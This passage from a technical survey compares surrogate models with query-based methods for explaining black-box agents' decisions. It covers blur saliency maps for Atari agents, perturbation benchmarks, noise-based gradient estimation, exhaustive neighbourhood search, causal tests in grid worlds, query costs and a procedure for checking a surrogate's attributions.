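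4. Closed-loop accuracy: whether the surrogate, once fixed, predicts the course of new runs with the real language model.

All three surrogates passed on held-out situations, but only the one for the numerical summary got past the third level. For one table, the training data contained similar situations, but the language model had tended to move in them and tended to stay put in the real runs. For the other table, every situation from the runs had an exact match in the surrogate's inputs, but the language model's responses at matching points disagreed so much that only 5.3% of 1,430 situations counted as supported. Ezaki and colleagues can't say whether the inputs left something out, the measurements were noisy or the language model had changed.

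Even the remaining surrogate had to be revised, because its first version gave an average probability of 0.13 to staying still in situations where the language model always moved. The team froze the revised version and compared both versions with 44 new runs. The average error in how often agents moved fell by 0.057, and the error in how closely they lined up at the end fell by 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some individual outcomes got worse.

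The third level is the most useful addition for someone copying a robot, because it can reveal a problem before an expensive trial. The analyst lists the observations that arise when the robot is in control, finds the nearest ones in the training data, and checks whether the robot acted similarly in them. The analyst needs more data if even the nearest observations are very different. If they are close but the robot's actions conflict, this suggests that the robot uses a memory or a sensor that the surrogate lacks.

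None of the four levels tests attributions, and this study includes a clear case where a surrogate's attributions would be incomplete. Adding irrelevant text to the same summary figures shifted the language model's action probabilities by an average of 0.414, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The surrogates take only numbers as input, so a surrogate would have no gradient for the wording, however well it predicted the agents' movements.

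## Explanations from queries alone, and how they check a surrogate

An analyst who can query a closed agent may not need a surrogate. They can change part of the agent's input, see whether its action changes, and attribute the action to the parts that made a difference. Because this tests the agent itself, the explanation contains no errors from imitation. Querying is therefore the strongest alternative to a surrogate and also the best way to check one. However, it can take many queries, and it is hard to find changes whose effects are easy to interpret.

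### Blurring one part of an image at a time

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explained game-playing agents by blurring a small part of the screen and measuring how much the agent's output changed. If $x$ is the current frame and $B(x)$ is a blurred copy, the altered frame is

$$x' = x\odot(1-M) + B(x)\odot M.$$

The mask $M$ is largest at the chosen point and fades towards 0 around it, and $\odot$ multiplies images pixel by pixel. The saliency of that point is

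$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|u(x)-u(x')\|^2,$$

where $u$ lists the agent's scores for its actions before they become probabilities. If blurring the ball changes three scores from (2.0, 0.5, 0.1) to (1.4, 0.9, 0.1), the ball's saliency is ½ × (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26. The team repeated this at every fifth pixel across and down. The method needs the agent's scores but not its weights.

In their most convincing test of saliency maps, Greydanus and colleagues already knew the correct answer. They added pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the action a strong expert had chosen, and trained networks to imitate the expert from these frames. For control networks, the same pixels held random values. Both kinds of network played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two kinds in all three games.

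The networks in this test were surrogates trained by behaviour cloning. The team computed the hints from the expert's choices, so the expert can't have used them. A map that correctly showed a network relying on the hints would therefore be wrong about the expert.

Other findings are harder to interpret. While a Pong agent was setting up a winning shot, blurring its own paddle changed its scores but blurring the ball hardly did. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting the game's predictability. However, they blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a memory, so it may have located the ball from earlier, unblurred frames.

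### How far to trust the maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Only 3 of the claims came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

They tested the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall of bricks. Their agent's map was bright around the tunnel, so if the claim were right, the bright area should have moved when the tunnel did. They edited the game to mirror the bricks, and then mirrored the ball and paddle as well, but the pattern did not reappear around the moved tunnel in either case. This is evidence against reading the map as a sign that the agent aims at the tunnel. The test doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball, but the analyst could find that out by letting the altered game run on.

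The maps also depend on how the analyst hides pixels. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five mapping methods on agents for four games. The researchers covered the whole frame, uncovered 84 pixels at a time in order of their rank on a map, and recorded the agent's value for its original action. With a good map, that value should recover quickly, which gives a high score. The table gives average scores for the Pac-Man agent, with maps made by sliding a small patch over the frame.

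| Map | Frame covered in black | Frame covered in random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made with grey patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Each kind of map did better than a random ranking with one covering colour and worse with the other. A map made with one colour shows how sensitive the agent is to that change, because neither colour is a neutral way to delete a pixel.

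Huber and colleagues also found a weakness in the blur method's formula. When they randomised the weights of the agent's output layer, the maps changed little, although that layer most directly influences the choice of action. The formula adds up changes in all the actions' scores, so a region can get high saliency even if blurring it affects only the scores of actions the agent would never take. Counting only the change in the chosen action's score made the maps depend much more on those weights.

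The same difficulty arises with robots. In *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a policy succeeded in 22.7% of episodes when its scene camera returned a black image. Success rose to 64.7% when the researchers replaced the network's internal code for that image with an average code from normal training images, even though the camera still supplied no current information. Testing only the black image would therefore greatly overestimate how much the policy needs that camera. Outsiders can't edit internal codes, but they can compare the policy's performance when it receives a black image with its performance when it receives an ordinary image from another moment.

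### Estimating gradients from random noise

Blurring measures the response to a fairly large change. An analyst who wants gradients can instead add random noise to the whole input many times and see which parts of the noise go along with a higher output. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, use the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x+z_i)\,z_i,$$

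where $F$ is the output to explain, $n$ is the number of queries, and each $z_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every input. To see why it works, suppose $F(x+z)$ is close to $F(x) + g\cdot z$, where $g$ is the true gradient. Multiply this by the noise on one input and average over many draws. The $F(x)$ part averages to zero, and so do the products with noise on other inputs. That leaves $\sigma^2$ times the derivative for the chosen input, and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives the derivative.

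The estimate's average is the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input, so it depends on the noise scale $\sigma$. For the oscillating function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the average estimate is about 1 everywhere when $\sigma = 0.01$, but close to the true, rapidly changing slope when $\sigma = 0.0001$.

Unlike finite differences, the estimate also works for agents that output only a choice. If $F$ is 1 when the agent turns left and 0 otherwise, the estimate gives the gradient of how often the agent turns left under noise.

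The gradient estimates are inaccurate for large images, however. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimates with the real gradients of image classifiers that take 150,528 input values, and found a cosine similarity of 0.114 after 10,000 queries and 0.205 after 100,000. Part of the problem is the number of inputs. Even if $F$ were linear and the analyst subtracted $F(x)$ from each output to reduce the variance, the similarity would be about $\sqrt{n/(n+d)}$ for $n$ queries and $d$ inputs, which is 0.25 for 10,000 queries and 0.63 for 100,000. Adding noise to one small block of the image at a time raised the measured similarity to 0.385 at best, an angle of 67 degrees from the true gradient.

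Saliency maps built from estimated gradients still scored slightly better than maps built from real gradients when Zhang and colleagues hid or revealed the highlighted pixels. They attribute this to the smoothing effect of the noise. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the estimated gradient is accurate.

### Searching every nearby situation

If the input is a short list of discrete facts, the analyst can search nearby situations exhaustively. STACHE starts from the actual situation, queries the agent on every situation one step away, and continues outwards from those where the action stays the same. A step changes one number by one unit or switches one category to another. The search finds the connected region in which the agent would act the same way, and the smallest changes that would make it act differently. The agent must be deterministic and able to answer for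 any situation the search reaches.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested STACHE on a taxi game with 500 situations, combining 25 taxi positions, 5 passenger locations and 4 destinations. A trained agent on the passenger's square chose to pick the passenger up, and the region contained only 3 situations, which differed only in destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action. In another situation, the agent was driving south towards a passenger, and the region contained 125 situations. A half-trained agent in the same spot drove the wrong way, and any one-step change altered its action.

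These answers are exact for the agent, which a surrogate can't guarantee, but the method is practical only in small worlds. An 84 by 84 image with whole-number brightness values has up to 14,112 neighbours one step away and about 100 million two steps away. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops at the first distance where the action changes, but this helps only if that distance is short. The results also depend on which facts the analyst lists, and they can include impossible situations. In the taxi game, 96 of the 500 situations can't occur in play.

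### Changing the world instead of the input

Altered inputs are more realistic when the analyst changes the simulated world and lets the agent sense the result. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, used this approach on agents in simple grid worlds. In one, a reward lay at the left or right end of a maze, and the floor type always matched the reward's side. Two agents found the reward almost every time. When the team varied the reward's location independently of the floor, one agent still found it with a probability of 0.996, but the other's probability fell to about 0.5 because it had been following the floor. A surrogate trained on ordinary runs, where the floor always matched the reward's side, could have learned to follow either one.

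In another maze, a tile at the start indicated which way the agent should turn at the end. Two agents turned the correct way, although only one had an internal memory. Déletang and colleagues pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along. The agent with memory still succeeded with a probability of 0.996, but the probability for the agent without memory fell to 0.107 on one side and 0.004 on the other. It had been using its position in the corridor as a reminder of which way to turn. An experiment like this would help an analyst decide whether a surrogate needs a history of observations.

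The method works without the weights, but it needs a simulator that can reset, rewind and repeat a run with the same random numbers. The team used 1,000 runs for each estimate in the first maze. The method also can't separate sensors that measure the same thing.

Déletang and colleagues point out that such experiments may be impossible for an agent in the real world or for proprietary technology. The analyst then has to predict the agent's behaviour from a model of similar agents, and can't verify the predictions. Analysts also can't verify the predictions of a surrogate trained on recordings if they can't query the original agent.

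### What the queries cost

Consider an agent that sees one grey image of 84 by 84 pixels. Central finite differences raise and then lower each pixel slightly, which takes 2 × 7,056 = 14,112 queries per frame. A blur mask at every fifth pixel takes 17 × 17 = 289, plus one query for the original frame. (Greydanus and colleagues cropped their frames to 80 by 80, which needs only 256 masks.)

Training a surrogate takes a fixed number of queries, after which computing its gradients takes no more. The table uses 64,000 for this number, which is how many observation-action pairs Ziegler and colleagues first collected for the Go2.

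| Method | 1 frame | 221 frames | 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central differences | 14,112 | 3.1 million | 141 million |
| Blur masks | 289 | 63,869 | 2.9 million |
| Surrogate, fresh queries | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| Surrogate, existing recordings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A surrogate trained on fresh queries needs fewer queries than blur masks only when an analyst explains more than about 221 frames. An agent that acts 50 times a second produces that many frames in under five seconds, but explaining one crash takes far fewer. Compared with central differences, the surrogate needs fewer queries by the fifth frame. Training it on existing recordings requires no queries.

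The break-even point is only a rough guide, because the 64,000 pairs were for a policy that takes 57 inputs, not an image. Including the 32,000 further answers that Ziegler and colleagues collected would move it to 332 frames. ProtoX, the prototype-based surrogate for game agents, used 30,000 recorded pairs, which would put the break-even point at 104 frames. A surrogate for a robot with several cameras could need far more pairs.

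Query counts also don't measure accuracy. Central differences approximate the agent's own derivatives if its outputs are precise enough. Blur masks measure how the agent responds to blurring, which is a different quantity from its derivatives. A surrogate gives exact derivatives of itself, but these may be wrong for the agent, however few queries they need.

### Resets, memory and unfamiliar inputs

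These methods work best when two runs differ in only one respect. A simulator can guarantee this, but a physical robot can't return to exactly the same state, because its battery, joints and surroundings will have changed slightly. An analyst who has the controller as software can avoid this problem by feeding it recorded sensor readings. An analyst who has only the complete robot has to repeat trials and compare averages. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often a robot turns left, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, takes about 390 trials with the change and 390 without it.

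If the agent has a memory, every query must start from the same memory state, because otherwise the response to one blur mask could depend on the masks before it. An analyst who can't save and restore that state has to replay the episode before each altered frame. At step 500, testing all 289 masks this way takes 144,500 calls.

Altered images may also be unlike anything the agent has seen. Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, object that perturbation methods follow fixed rules and alter each region separately, so the altered pixels may not form a physically meaningful scene. Because their agents were sensitive to zeroed and blurred pixels, the researchers filled hidden areas with a constant chosen for each game. Their method trains a network to produce the maps, but this training passes gradients through the agent and so requires its weights.

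An analyst sometimes has to use unfamiliar inputs, for example to separate the effects of two sensors whose readings have always agreed. Keeping the difference between the readings within ordinary sensor noise reduces the risk.

### Using queries to check a surrogate

Surrogates and queries work well together, because a surrogate can cheaply narrow thousands of inputs down to a few that seem to matter, and queries can then test those few on the agent. A check could run as follows:

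1. Set aside decisions from different episodes, including failures, that played no part in training the surrogate.
2. For each decision, use the surrogate's gradients or integrated gradients to pick the most influential region of the input.
3. Pick nine random regions of the same size and shape.
4. Apply the same kind of change to each of the ten regions in turn, restoring the agent's memory every time, and record how far the agent's action moves.
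5. Count how often the surrogate's region has the largest effect, then repeat the test with another kind of change.

With one kind of change, each decision takes 11 queries, including one for the unaltered input, so 100 decisions take 1,100 queries, fewer than the blur maps for four frames need. If the surrogate's attributions carried no information about the agent, its region would come first in about 10 of the 100 decisions, give or take 3. A count of 60 would therefore be strong evidence that they do carry information, but a count of 12 could easily occur by chance.

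Random regions can be too easy to beat when most of the image is empty background. As in the tests on language models, a stricter check also compares against a simple baseline, such as the region around the nearest obstacle.

The check should also cover inputs the surrogate ranks as unimportant, because a surrogate can identify one real cause of the agent's action and miss another. The analyst can change many low-ranked inputs together and see whether the agent's action stays the same. If the action changes, either the surrogate has missed a cause or the combined change produced an input too unusual for a fair test.

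Ziegler and colleagues' sensor repairs come close to such a test. In one case, the Go2's rear-left thigh sensor read 0.3 radians too high, and the surrogate attributed 49% of the abnormal correction to that sensor. Replacing its reading with a normal one raised the number of successful walks from 3 of 16 to all 16. The study had no control in which a randomly chosen sensor was repaired, but repairing the sensor with the most unusual reading did not help overall, so the benefit depended on choosing the right sensor.

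When a test fails, the analyst should apply the same change to the surrogate. If the surrogate's action doesn't change either, the fault lies in the attribution method or in the size of the change, since a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. A larger sample of agent behaviour wouldn't fix this, but a different attribution method might.

If changing an input changes the surrogate's action but not the agent's, the surrogate's explanation of the decision is wrong or incomplete. The agent may be using a correlated input, as with the two tilt sensors. Or it may have a backup, like the delivery robot that brakes on either of two signals, so one test in which its action stays the same doesn't prove that it ignores the input. Changing the suspected inputs separately and then together can distinguish these cases.

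The analyst can then add the altered inputs and the agent's responses to the training data, as in DAgger, but must test the refitted surrogate on new decisions. If the surrogate keeps failing these tests in one kind of situation, the analyst should stop using its attributions there, even if its actions match the agent's perfectly. For a single important decision, such as one that led to a collision, querying the agent directly is safer than relying on the surrogate's average performance.
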